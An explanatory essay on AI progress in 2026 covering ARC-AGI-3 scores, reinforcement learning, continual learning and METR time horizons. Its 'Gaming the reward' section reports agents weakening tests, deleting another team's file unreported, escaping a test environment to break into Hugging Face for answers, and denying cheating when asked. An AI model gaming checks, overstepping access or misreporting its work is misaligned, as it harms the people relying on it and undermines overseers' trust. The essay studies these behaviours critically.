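With the adapter and its highest reasoning setting, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Once the leading models have worked out a game's mechanics, they generally play about as efficiently as people, although ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more exploratory moves than people even after it learned to finish the games. The count includes both moves that explore and moves that carry out a plan, so some of Astra's advantage may come from better planning. But Astra could hardly have finished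 in so few moves if it had explored wastefully.

Newer models have scored higher still. The table combines the scores in ARC Prize's *Results* with scores for the standard setup. Some of the standard-setup scores come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a report on the results that the foundation released on 4 December. A dash means that no separate figure for the standard setup is available here.

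| Model | Listed in 2026 | Standard setup | Score in the results list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | – | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.95% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | – | 99.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

Even in the standard setup, where Claude Fable 5.2 leads, the best models are no longer far from the top of the scale. Smaller systems can also do well. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the 2026 competition, which required entries to run without internet access, by scoring 72.56% on the fully private games.

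Some people took Astra's result as a sign that general intelligence had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) quotes Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, as saying that "AGI has arrived", and Greg Brockman as saying "I do think we're there". It notes that neither gave a definition or a test. ARC Prize had warned at the launch that saturating the benchmark would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and repeated the warning for Astra. The games are small and deterministic, with fixed goals, while the real world is much more open-ended.

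That seriously limits what the scores show about gaining information. In a deterministic game, trying a key once can be enough to learn what it does in that situation. A doctor who tries a treatment on one patient learns much less, because the patient might have recovered anyway, and cannot start over if the treatment does harm. The foundation's next test, ARC-AGI-4, is due in early 2027 and will address a different gap, the ability to come up with new ideas.

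### Learning to experiment from records

A system trained only on records can still learn to deal with causes, despite what the bell example might suggest. The computer scientist Judea Pearl has argued that a system that only fits observed data, with no reference to the world outside the data, cannot get beyond associations. But *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) showed that a learner can pick up a method of experimenting from records of other people's experiments, then use it to discover causes that the records never contained.

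Their simplest experiment used five variables, A to E, with new causal links in every episode. An expert program began each episode by setting every variable in turn and observing the effect on the others. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and chose the best intervention. During training, the learner learned to predict the expert's actions but took none of its own. In every training episode, D had no effect on E, even indirectly. In the test episodes, the learner had to act, and E depended most strongly on D.

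The learner earned close to the best possible reward. Its choices also matched the ideal ones better than four simpler strategies did, including repeating whichever trial had given the highest value and going by correlations. No training episode contained the link from D to E, so the learner had to discover it through its own trials rather than memorize it. A follow-up experiment confirmed that the learner needed to intervene during the test, not just observe.

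Lampinen and colleagues also tried a version with ten variables, in which a cue marked the five that mattered. The learner soon tested exactly those five, even in combinations it had never seen an expert test. In a harder task, it saw pictures of objects that differed in color, shape and texture, and one of these properties determined the reward. The learner could find out which one by changing an object with a "magic wand". It succeeded at this task too, but it learned much less readily without verbal explanations of what each experiment had shown.

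The last experiment was the closest to today's agents. It used a text version of the object task to test Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) trained only to predict text. The prompt contained four worked examples, in which only two of the three properties ever determined the reward. The model could handle cases that depended on the third property, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

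These results are possible because someone who reads the report of an experiment gets the same evidence as the person who did it. The web is full of such reports, from scientific papers to programmers' accounts of how they tracked down a fault. A model trained to predict this text has learned from many accounts of people intervening, observing and drawing conclusions, so Pearl's objection applies to it less strongly than to a system trained only on logbooks.

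Imitation can fail when the expert knows something the learner can't see. A watchman who knows that the bell controls the light will ring it whenever he needs light. Someone who copies him in a building where a timer controls both will ring the bell just as confidently and stay in the dark. Earlier work by Ortega and others, which Lampinen and colleagues discuss, found that expert demonstrations alone are not enough in general, for this sort of reason. The expert in the five-variable task avoided the problem by experimenting openly before using what it had learned, but real records often leave out the experiments.

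The experiments were also small. The causal systems had only a few variables and no feedback loops, and the learner had a short list of possible actions. Lampinen and colleagues expected systems with some active training to develop more robust strategies, and they did not claim that passive learning is as good as active learning.

### Acting in training and acting in use

A system might need to act during training, or only later, when someone uses it. In the five-variable experiment, the learner took no actions in training but needed to act in the test. This is evidence that a system can learn how to experiment without acting during training, at least for simple problems. It also supports the claim that a system facing an unfamiliar situation needs the results of new interventions.

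Work on ARC-AGI-3 supports the same conclusion about use, with much more capable systems and much harder problems. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes competition agents that run on an open-source language model and test their guesses about a game with short bursts of moves. They keep files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. The developers trained no weights on the test games, so everything the agents learned by acting went into text and files. The agents also have no separately trained method of exploring. The best entry scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard.

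Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, got a similar result with Schema, a scaffold in which the model writes its current theory of the game as a program and checks it against the record of past moves. They left the models' weights unchanged and report about 99% with two Claude models. This is weaker evidence than the verified scores, because they used a stronger model to rerun any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result. The 25 public games (183 levels, according to *Schema*, 2026) are also easier than the private ones. Still, the agent had to make moves before it had a reliable theory, because it could find the theory's errors only by making moves.

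None of this shows that passive training would be enough for a system as capable as Astra. Developers now train leading models by trial and error as well as on text, and we cannot tell from high scores on games how much each kind of training contributed. The ARC Prize Foundation reports that in March 2026 models trained only to predict text still did poorly on its first test, from 2019. That test consists of fixed puzzles with nothing to explore, so the models probably struggled more because of weak reasoning than because they lacked practice at acting.

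The claim that a model needs to act during use to get new evidence is well supported, but someone else could carry out the actions. As with the bargaining game earlier, a person could enter the model's moves into ARC-AGI-3 by hand without changing its score. The model has to choose each move based on what earlier moves revealed, and this can go on for a long time. In one of the notes ARC Prize published from Astra's games, the model was still tracking its position, its direction and what it was carrying at frame 708.

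## Learning from the results of actions

When an agent works out a game on ARC-AGI-3, it stores what it learns in its record and notes, and the model's weights don't change. Developers can also use the results of actions to change the weights, so that the model is more likely to repeat what worked. With enough of this training, a model can learn skills that no person demonstrated to it.

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton predict in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI will come to learn mostly from the results of its actions and much less from human text. They think imitation can make a system competent at many things people do, but probably can't produce superhuman ability in many important areas. Good human data is running out, and it doesn't contain discoveries people haven't made yet, such as new theorems. An agent's own attempts provide data that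 improves as the agent does, because a stronger agent can attempt harder things.

Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes mathematical proofs in a form a computer can check. It started with about 100,000 human-written proofs and generated about 100 million more by trial and error with a proof checker. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

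They also imagine an AI trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago, which might have explained a physical problem by the spirits in things. One trained on the thought of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got beyond each of these views by testing ideas against the world, so a system that cannot do so will go on repeating what its teachers believed. This is convincing as history, though different people can do the testing and the thinking. Johannes Kepler worked out the orbits of the planets from Tycho Brahe's observations.

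Silver and Sutton want agents that learn over months or years instead of one conversation at a time, and that receive "grounded" rewards, which come from the consequences of their actions. A system that learns from an expert's ratings of cake recipes can't discover a recipe that is better than the expert realizes, but it can if someone bakes the cakes and reports how they taste. Since a person does the baking, even a question-answering system could learn from these reports, though an agent can collect far more results without waiting for people.

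### Sutton's case against starting from text

According to the joint paper, today's technology, with the right algorithms, is already a strong enough foundation. Sutton took a harder line five months later in *Richard Sutton*, his conversation with Patel. He said that "having a goal is the essence of intelligence", and that a system without one is merely behaving. Predicting the next token is not a goal in his sense, because the prediction doesn't change the world. Without a goal, he argued, there is no right thing to say and therefore nothing to learn from. A language model in conversation gets no signal of whether its last reply was right, and an unexpected response doesn't change the model.

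The part about goals is mostly a definition, which people who define intelligence by a list of abilities can reject, but the part about feedback is a claim about how learning works.

Patel objected that developers now train language models by reinforcement learning after training them on text, and that a model which wins gold at the Mathematical Olympiad surely has the goal of getting the problems right. Sutton accepted that such a system can have the goal of finding a proof. But he considers mathematics a special case because the consequences of assumptions can be computed, while the consequences of acting in the physical world have to be learned.

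He also rejected text as a starting point for learning from experience. He conceded that starting from human knowledge doesn't have to be bad in principle, but he objected to it on historical grounds. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he argued that methods built on human knowledge keep losing to methods that make better use of growing computing power. He suspects that researchers become attached to the knowledge they build into their methods.

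### One step of reinforcement learning

Some simple arithmetic shows why developers start with text anyway. Suppose a system can take action A or action B, and has a score for each, *a* and *b*. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(A) = e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b*)

Both scores start at 0, so each action has a probability of 0.5. The system picks A and earns a reward *R*. A policy-gradient method, a kind of reinforcement learning that Sutton helped to invent, then makes two changes, where α is the step size:

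- *a* rises by α × *R* × (1 − P(A)).
- *b* falls by α × *R* × P(B).

With α = 1 and *R* = 1, *a* becomes 0.5 and *b* becomes −0.5. The new probability of A is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73. If the system picks A again and earns the same reward, the probability rises to about 0.82. If the first reward had been 0, neither number would have changed, and the system would have learned nothing from the attempt.

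Developers often compare each reward with the average over several attempts at the same task, so that a failure makes an action less likely. This doesn't help if every attempt fails, because every reward then equals the average and the scores don't change.

A system therefore learns almost nothing from a task it solves once in 10,000 tries. If only one action earns the reward and its probability is *p*, that action's score rises by an average of *p* × (1 − *p*) per attempt. This is 0.25 when *p* is one half, but about 0.0001 when *p* is one in 10,000. At that rate, a batch of 64 attempts has about a 0.6% chance of including any success.

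A network with random weights would succeed far less often than once in 10,000 attempts. If its vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, a program of only 20 tokens is one of about 10^94 possible sequences. Pre-training on text makes nearly all of these extremely unlikely and leaves a much smaller set of sensible attempts. If that raises the success rate to one in ten, a batch of 64 attempts has a 99.9% chance of containing a success that reinforcement learning can make more likely.

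Patel made essentially this argument to Sutton, describing text training as a "prior", a reasonable first guess that experience can improve. Sutton replied that a guess must be about some truth, and that text prediction supplies none. But the calculation only requires a text model to produce useful actions now and then, whether or not its probabilities are beliefs about anything. AlphaProof, which Silver and Sutton themselves use as an example, started from human proofs.

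AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, learned Go and chess from experience alone, which shows that a system can sometimes learn without human examples. Board games suit this kind of learning unusually well because the system can play against a copy of itself, and most jobs have no equivalent opponent. Even a beginner wins about half of its games this way, so success is never rare, and the opponent improves at the same rate.

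Long tasks are also harder to learn from because an agent may take 200 steps and earn a single reward at the end. The simplest methods then reinforce the useless steps along with the good ones. Sutton's solution is temporal difference learning, in which the system also learns to predict the final outcome. If a chess program's estimate of its chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.7 when it takes a piece, the program can use the increase of 0.2 as an immediate reward for that move. He told Patel that the same process works for someone who spends ten years building a company. But a chess program can play millions of games to learn which positions lead to a win, while a person can build only a few companies.

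### Why verifiable tasks improved fastest

Mathematics and programming suit this kind of training because a computer can check the result. A proof checker can accept or reject a proof with little computation, and persuasive writing doesn't affect the result. AlphaProof could multiply its stock of proofs a thousandfold because no person had to read them. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, 2026) calls the gap between such fields and other work a "growing chasm".

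Sutton gives a different explanation in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview about the company he founded with a former student. He says that AI can plan well in games and mathematics because people already know the rules. A program can look up what a move in Go will do, and the proof checker Lean computes what each step does to a proof. In other areas, a system must learn what its actions will do.

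Tasks with checkable results usually have known rules too, but in programming, results can be checked even when some of the rules are unknown. The agent that fixed the sales report had no rulebook for the shop's code and didn't foresee that its first repair would break refunds, but it could still run the tests. Programming is one of the fields where AI has improved most, so being able to check results seems to matter more than knowing the rules in advance.

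Developers can sometimes build a simulator to do the checking. The interviewer told Sutton and his co-founder, Khurram Javed, that newer self-driving car companies have trained mainly in simulation and then adapted their systems to real roads. Javed answered that engineers had to build the simulator, find out where it differed from the world and correct it. He would prefer an agent that does this itself. He didn't dispute that simulation works for driving, but his answer suggests that the method will spread slowly to work that nobody has paid engineers to simulate.

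Silver and Sutton think that many signals in the world, such as sales, exam results, energy use and heart rate, could serve as rewards for open-ended tasks. They propose that a neural network should choose and combine these signals to suit the user's goal, with occasional corrections from the user. Someone who wants to get fitter might have a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps. *Experience Is More Than Reward*, a blog post, objects that they don't explain how this would work. Signals can conflict. Harder exercise might improve someone's heart rate but worsen their sleep, so the process needs a way to decide which matters more. Results can also be slow to arrive. Silver and Sutton point out that a new drug still needs trials, however good the AI that designed it.

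Developers train on some work of this kind. Javed gives the example of Cursor, a programming tools company that collects data from many users of its autocomplete feature and updates the model's weights in batches. A programmer's response shows whether a suggestion was what they wanted, which no automatic test can determine. For much professional work, developers buy human judgment instead. Beren Millidge has described billions of dollars going to doctors, scientists and other experts who write questions and example answers. This works, but expanding it takes more experts as well as more computing power.

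Much therefore depends on whether skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to other tasks. Sutton told Patel that nothing in the training algorithm makes a network generalize well, and that when a network does, it is usually because researchers tinkered with it until it did. Patel pointed to programming, where many different designs can meet a specification and models have become better at choosing ones that developers like. This is some evidence that models can show good judgment on questions a test alone can't settle, although they may have learned part of it from human ratings and examples.

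### Gaming the reward

An agent can also learn the wrong thing from a check. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines reward hacking as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. For example, an agent might make a failing test pass by weakening the test.

The policy-gradient calculation shows how training can encourage cheating. Suppose an agent is equally likely to attempt an honest repair, which passes the tests 20% of the time, or to weaken the tests, which always makes them pass. If passing earns a reward of 1 and failing earns 0, the average reward is 0.6. On average, a step of size 1 raises the score for cheating by 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.2 and lowers the score for honest repair by the same amount. The probability of cheating rises from 0.5 to about 0.6, and it will keep rising with further training. The developer's intentions affect the calculation only through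 the reward.

Cheating is common among deployed models, but the rates vary greatly. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

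The table gives the average share of runs in which each agent cheated. It combines the tracker's figures with those in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
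| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Google DeepMind's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so training by trial and error does not always produce a high rate. The low rates are harder to interpret. Efroni notes that people and language models can both be unreliable at spotting cheating, and he instead plants loopholes in tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one. A model may also behave well in 25 scenarios and badly in a situation that nobody thought to include. InternetUA reports that in July, OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in the same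 month, the UK's AI Security Institute found that all five leading models it tested cheated on such tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

Silver and Sutton expected people to notice bad rewards and correct them along the way, much as managers change a target when staff start to game it, though they said this was not guaranteed to work perfectly. Correction is most likely to work where someone can see the damage quickly. On open-ended tasks, the reward signals only roughly reflect what people want, and a gamed result can look good for a long time.

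### The continual-learning objection

All of this training happens before anyone uses the model. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) argues that this alone shows AI is far from general intelligence. Companies build practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel, and AI laboratories pay for them. People don't rehearse every piece of software they might someday need. Patel reasons that if models will soon learn on the job as people do, the advance training is pointless, and if they won't, general intelligence is not imminent.

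Patel's best example comes from a dinner with a biologist who had recently been looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table said this was a textbook problem and they could easily train a model for it. Patel thought this missed the point, because another laboratory prepares its slides differently and the biologist will have a different small problem next week. Nobody can build a training program for each case, and human workers are valuable because they don't need one.

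Patel considers the reply that teaching a skill once, in training, is more efficient than having every copy learn it separately. He accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but says people underrate how much of a job is specific to one company. Sutton and Javed make a similar argument, which they call the big world hypothesis. They argue that the world is so much more complex than any agent that no training can cover all of it, so an agent has to keep learning about the part of the world it encounters.

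The objection identifies a real weakness, which Hassabis also emphasizes, but its dilemma leaves out other possibilities. Laboratories have products to sell this year, so they would have reason to train models in useful skills even if they expected better learners soon. A model might also learn on the job, but slowly, and so benefit from earlier training. Medical students spend years in training before they treat patients alone, and still learn a great deal afterward. Sutton would say that school is an exception, and that an infant or a squirrel learns without it, but neither learns specialized skills such as reading slides that way.

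Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in February 2026 that he doubted continual learning was necessary, and suggested that leaving it out might be a way to make AI safe. A model whose weights stay fixed is at least the same model that its developers tested. Silver and Sutton see a safety benefit in continual learning, since an agent that keeps learning could notice that people are unhappy with what it does and change its behavior.

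### Contexts, notes and retraining

A model can adapt without changes to its weights if the relevant experience is in its context. Silver and Sutton count this as learning, because their definition of reinforcement learning allows adaptation "by any means". If an office worker's useful emails, documents and notes came to 20,000 tokens a day, they would fill a million-token context window in 50 working days and a ten-million-token window in about two years. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* estimates that context lengths have been growing thirtyfold a year and that models are getting much better at using them. It also warns that very long contexts could be slow and expensive without further progress in hardware and algorithms.

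The newsletter Interconnects argues, in reply to Patel, that continual learning as he describes it is "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". In this view, a model already has enough ability but lacks good access to the user's information. Like Patel, the newsletter describes current language models as hopeless at continual learning without memory features that provide this access.

Results from 2026 partly support this reply. On ARC-AGI-3, keeping a model's earlier reasoning raised its score sharply without changing its weights. But a game has only a few rules and ends after several hundred moves, while the biologist's work goes on for years and involves distinctions that may be hard to put into words.

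*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports that agents carried a bad lesson from one task to another. In 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, the agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. A third of them cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Of those who saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated, so a shared memory can spread a mistake after a reviewer has caught it.

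Frequent retraining does change the weights. For example, a developer could release a new model every month, trained on successful runs of its coding agent. *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* calls this a bandage because it would improve the model's general knowledge of programming but not its knowledge of where a particular job stands, which exists only in the temporary memory the model builds from its context. Javed has a related complaint about Cursor's updates, which pool the experience of many users. He wants to teach his own copy something specific without competing with 100,000 other people over what the model should learn.

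Updating one user's copy of the model after each new experience would address that complaint, but it can damage what the model learned earlier. Suppose a small program predicts delivery times by adding weights: 1 day for any parcel, plus 1 for a domestic address or 0 for a foreign one. It correctly predicts 2 days for domestic parcels, but then a foreign parcel takes 3 days instead of the predicted 1. If the program corrects the error by adding 1 to both weights it used, it correctly predicts 3 days for foreign parcels but now also predicts 3 for domestic ones, which is wrong. Researchers call severe damage of this kind catastrophic forgetting.

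Sutton says the problem is "totally curable". He proposes giving every weight its own step size, which the system also learns, so that well-established weights hardly move. In the delivery example, the program would leave the parcel weight unchanged and add 2 to the foreign weight, making both predictions correct. He would also keep adding new units with random weights, because the network loses its initial variety during ordinary training. He and his colleagues published this second idea in *Nature* as continual backpropagation. His company hopes to combine the two ideas in a large system in the next couple of years, so his confidence goes beyond the current results.

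Other companies are working on the same problem, including Engram, a memory startup that describes its models as "always training" in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*. Patel expects progress to be gradual, with early versions only partly capable of continual learning. In December 2025, he thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years. He also likes Millidge's suggestion that specialized agents could do jobs and send what they learn back to a central model.

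If one of these methods works on existing language models, the route claim still holds despite the objection. Javed doubts that his method would work on them. He says a network has to learn how to learn from the beginning, so developers would need to train a new foundation model instead of upgrading an old one. But he doesn't object to training it on as much text as they like before it starts work, and Sutton now says that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends". A system built that way might look much more like today's agents than Sutton's remarks to Patel suggested.

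## Completing long tasks without help

An agent whose weights never change can still do a long job if it avoids errors or repairs them as it goes. Suppose a job has *n* steps, all of which must succeed, and each succeeds with probability *p* regardless of the others. The job then succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right finishes a 100-step job 37% of the time, while one that gets 99.9% right finishes it 90% of the time.

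The same formula implies that an agent finishes jobs of ln(0.5)/ln(*p*) steps half the time. That length is 69 steps at 99% reliability per step and 693 at 99.9%. The second agent would score only 0.9 percentage points higher on a test of single steps, yet it can do jobs ten times as long. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin uses this effect to explain why programmers suddenly found agents useful in late 2025. He says agents had become reliable enough at each step that delegating a well-specified task was faster than doing it oneself.

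The calculation treats every error as fatal, but agents can repair some of them. If an agent makes an error on a fraction *e* of its steps and repairs a fraction *r* of those errors, it finishes the job with probability

(1 − *e* × (1 − *r*))ⁿ.

If an agent makes errors on 1% of steps, repairing nine out of ten of them raises its success rate over 100 steps from 37% to 90%. Making a tenth as many errors would have the same effect. The agent that fixed the shop's sales report broke the refunds while doing so, but a failing test revealed the mistake and the agent corrected it. Without that test, it would have reported success and left the refunds wrong.

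Repair only works if the agent notices the error and can still undo it. An agent that deletes the only copy of a file may notice at once but have no way to recover it. Repairs also take extra steps, which can go wrong.

### METR's time horizon

Measuring a task's length in steps is awkward, because one agent may do with a single command what another does with ten. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead measures how long skilled people need to do the task. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed at a given rate, usually 50%.

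METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, with clear instructions, and software can score the results. METR pays professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that times of one hour and four hours average to two. For some tasks it relies on experts' estimates instead. Each agent gets six runs at each task, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. METR then fits a curve to the results:

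P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time people need for a task, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's first study, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. If β is 1, its predicted chance of success is 80% on a 15-minute task and 33% on a two-hour one.

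The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person would need for the task. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up. Its typical long task is debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand.

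The people whose work METR times are new to the project. Wiblin thinks someone who already knew the software might sometimes need only a tenth of the time. A ten-hour task on METR's scale could then take a regular employee an hour.

### How fast the horizon has grown

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, it found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), released in January, expanded the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and found faster growth since 2023, with a doubling time of 131 days (interval 107 to 161).

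The table gives METR's estimates for some well-known models on the larger set. The last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
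| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the record would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, after the 12-hour result for Opus 4.6, that already felt much too conservative. But Cotra doesn't take the 12 hours literally. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. The best models were also solving nearly all the tasks, which makes it hard to tell the models apart. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

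METR has since added much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models are also becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an *MIT Technology Review* report, some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding.

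The growth rate is more certain than the time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if the human times were all wrong by as much as individual people differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For Opus 4.6, the range would be about 5 to 28 hours, before counting other sources of error.

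Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes are nearly as difficult for AI systems as tasks that take 30 minutes, and that difficulty rises steadily beyond that. Extending AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though METR's graph shows both as a tenfold gain.

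### Ord's constant failure rate

A 50% success rate is too low for most jobs. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to work out the horizon at higher rates. He supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work, however far it has got. Success then halves with every additional *h*, as with radioactive decay:

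P(success) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

The horizon at success rate *q* is *h* × ln(*q*)/ln(0.5), where *h* is the 50% horizon. If *h* is 10 hours, the horizon is 3.2 hours at 80%, 1.5 hours at 90% and 9 minutes at 99%. The model also explains why an agent that can do a day's work may not be able to do two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of finishing each day's part, it has only a 25% chance of finishing both.

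On this model, the 99% horizon is about a 69th of the 50% horizon, or six doublings shorter. With a doubling time of seven months, agents would need nearly four years to go from succeeding at a task 50% of the time to succeeding 99% of the time. With the four-month doubling time that Wiblin reports since mid-2024, they would need about two years.

Ord thought the good fit of a constant failure rate to METR's data was indirect evidence about why agents fail. It suggested to him that long tasks have many parts, that failing any one part fails the whole task, and that agents are bad at recovering from earlier mistakes. People seemed to do better. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have had only about a 0.4% chance at 12 hours, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time.

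In February 2026, Ord withdrew the hypothesis. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* accepts a reanalysis of METR's data that used a more flexible formula, the Weibull curve:

P(success) = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*k*)

This is Ord's original model when *k* is 1, but when *k* is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. The estimates of *k* were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. An agent with a 10-hour horizon and a *k* of 0.6 would reach an 80% success rate only on tasks of about 1.5 hours, and 99% only on tasks of about half a minute. On very long tasks it would do better than the original model predicted, with a 6% chance of completing a 100-hour task instead of 0.1%. A person with the same 10-hour horizon would have about a 20% chance.

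The half-minute figure is uncertain, because METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord concludes that horizons at 99% reliability, which much useful work requires, are deeply uncertain. METR doesn't report them, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short. Even the 80% horizon depends partly on the shape of the curve. METR (2026) notes that a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model improves at the hardest tasks, because the fitted curve has too few parameters to fit both ends of the data.

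A falling curve also doesn't show that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 50% chance of getting through each hour of a hard one, and half the tasks are of each kind. Its failure rate is constant within each task. But across all tasks, the failure rate among runs still going falls from 30% in the first hour to 16% in the fourth, because most of the remaining runs are on easy tasks. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that neither METR's curve nor the Weibull curve can rule out a failure rate that *rises* during a task, however accurately the curves are measured.

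Repeated runs suggest that a large share of failures come from tasks the agent can't do, rather than from bad luck along the way. METR found that GPT-5, on tasks close to its horizon, always succeeded at about a third, never succeeded at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao cites a similar finding across METR's data, where an agent's runs at the same task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

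This limits how much an agent can gain by retrying. If it had a 50% chance of success on each attempt at any task and could tell when it had succeeded, five attempts would give it a 97% success rate. But if it can't do a third of the tasks, its success rate can't exceed 67%, however many attempts it makes.

But length itself does seem to make models less accurate. Zhao ran four experiments in which two openly available models worked through a series of steps that software could check individually. Asking for twice as many steps lowered the models' accuracy on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. The longer lists that the models had to look things up in seemed to cause most of the effect on one model and about half on the other. The simple *p*ⁿ formula omits this effect because it assumes that a step is equally easy in a short task and a long one. The steps were artificial,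 and the effect might be smaller for stronger models or more natural tasks.

### Long runs on problems with checkable answers

Several of the longest tasks that AI agents completed in 2026 were problems nobody had solved before, so there was no human time to compare them with. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed US standard for quantum-resistant digital signatures that had survived two years of expert review. The model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. For a strength of 128 bits, for example, this would cut the work of breaking a key from about 2^128 operations to 2^64. The model took 60 hours, and its usage cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the day after Anthropic published the attack.

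In early November, a research system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) reports that the system, which ran a non-public Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. The theorem implies that, for yes-or-no questions about most random inputs, a quantum computer can't reach an answer with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer. The proof checker Lean certified the proof, and human experts have since worked through it.

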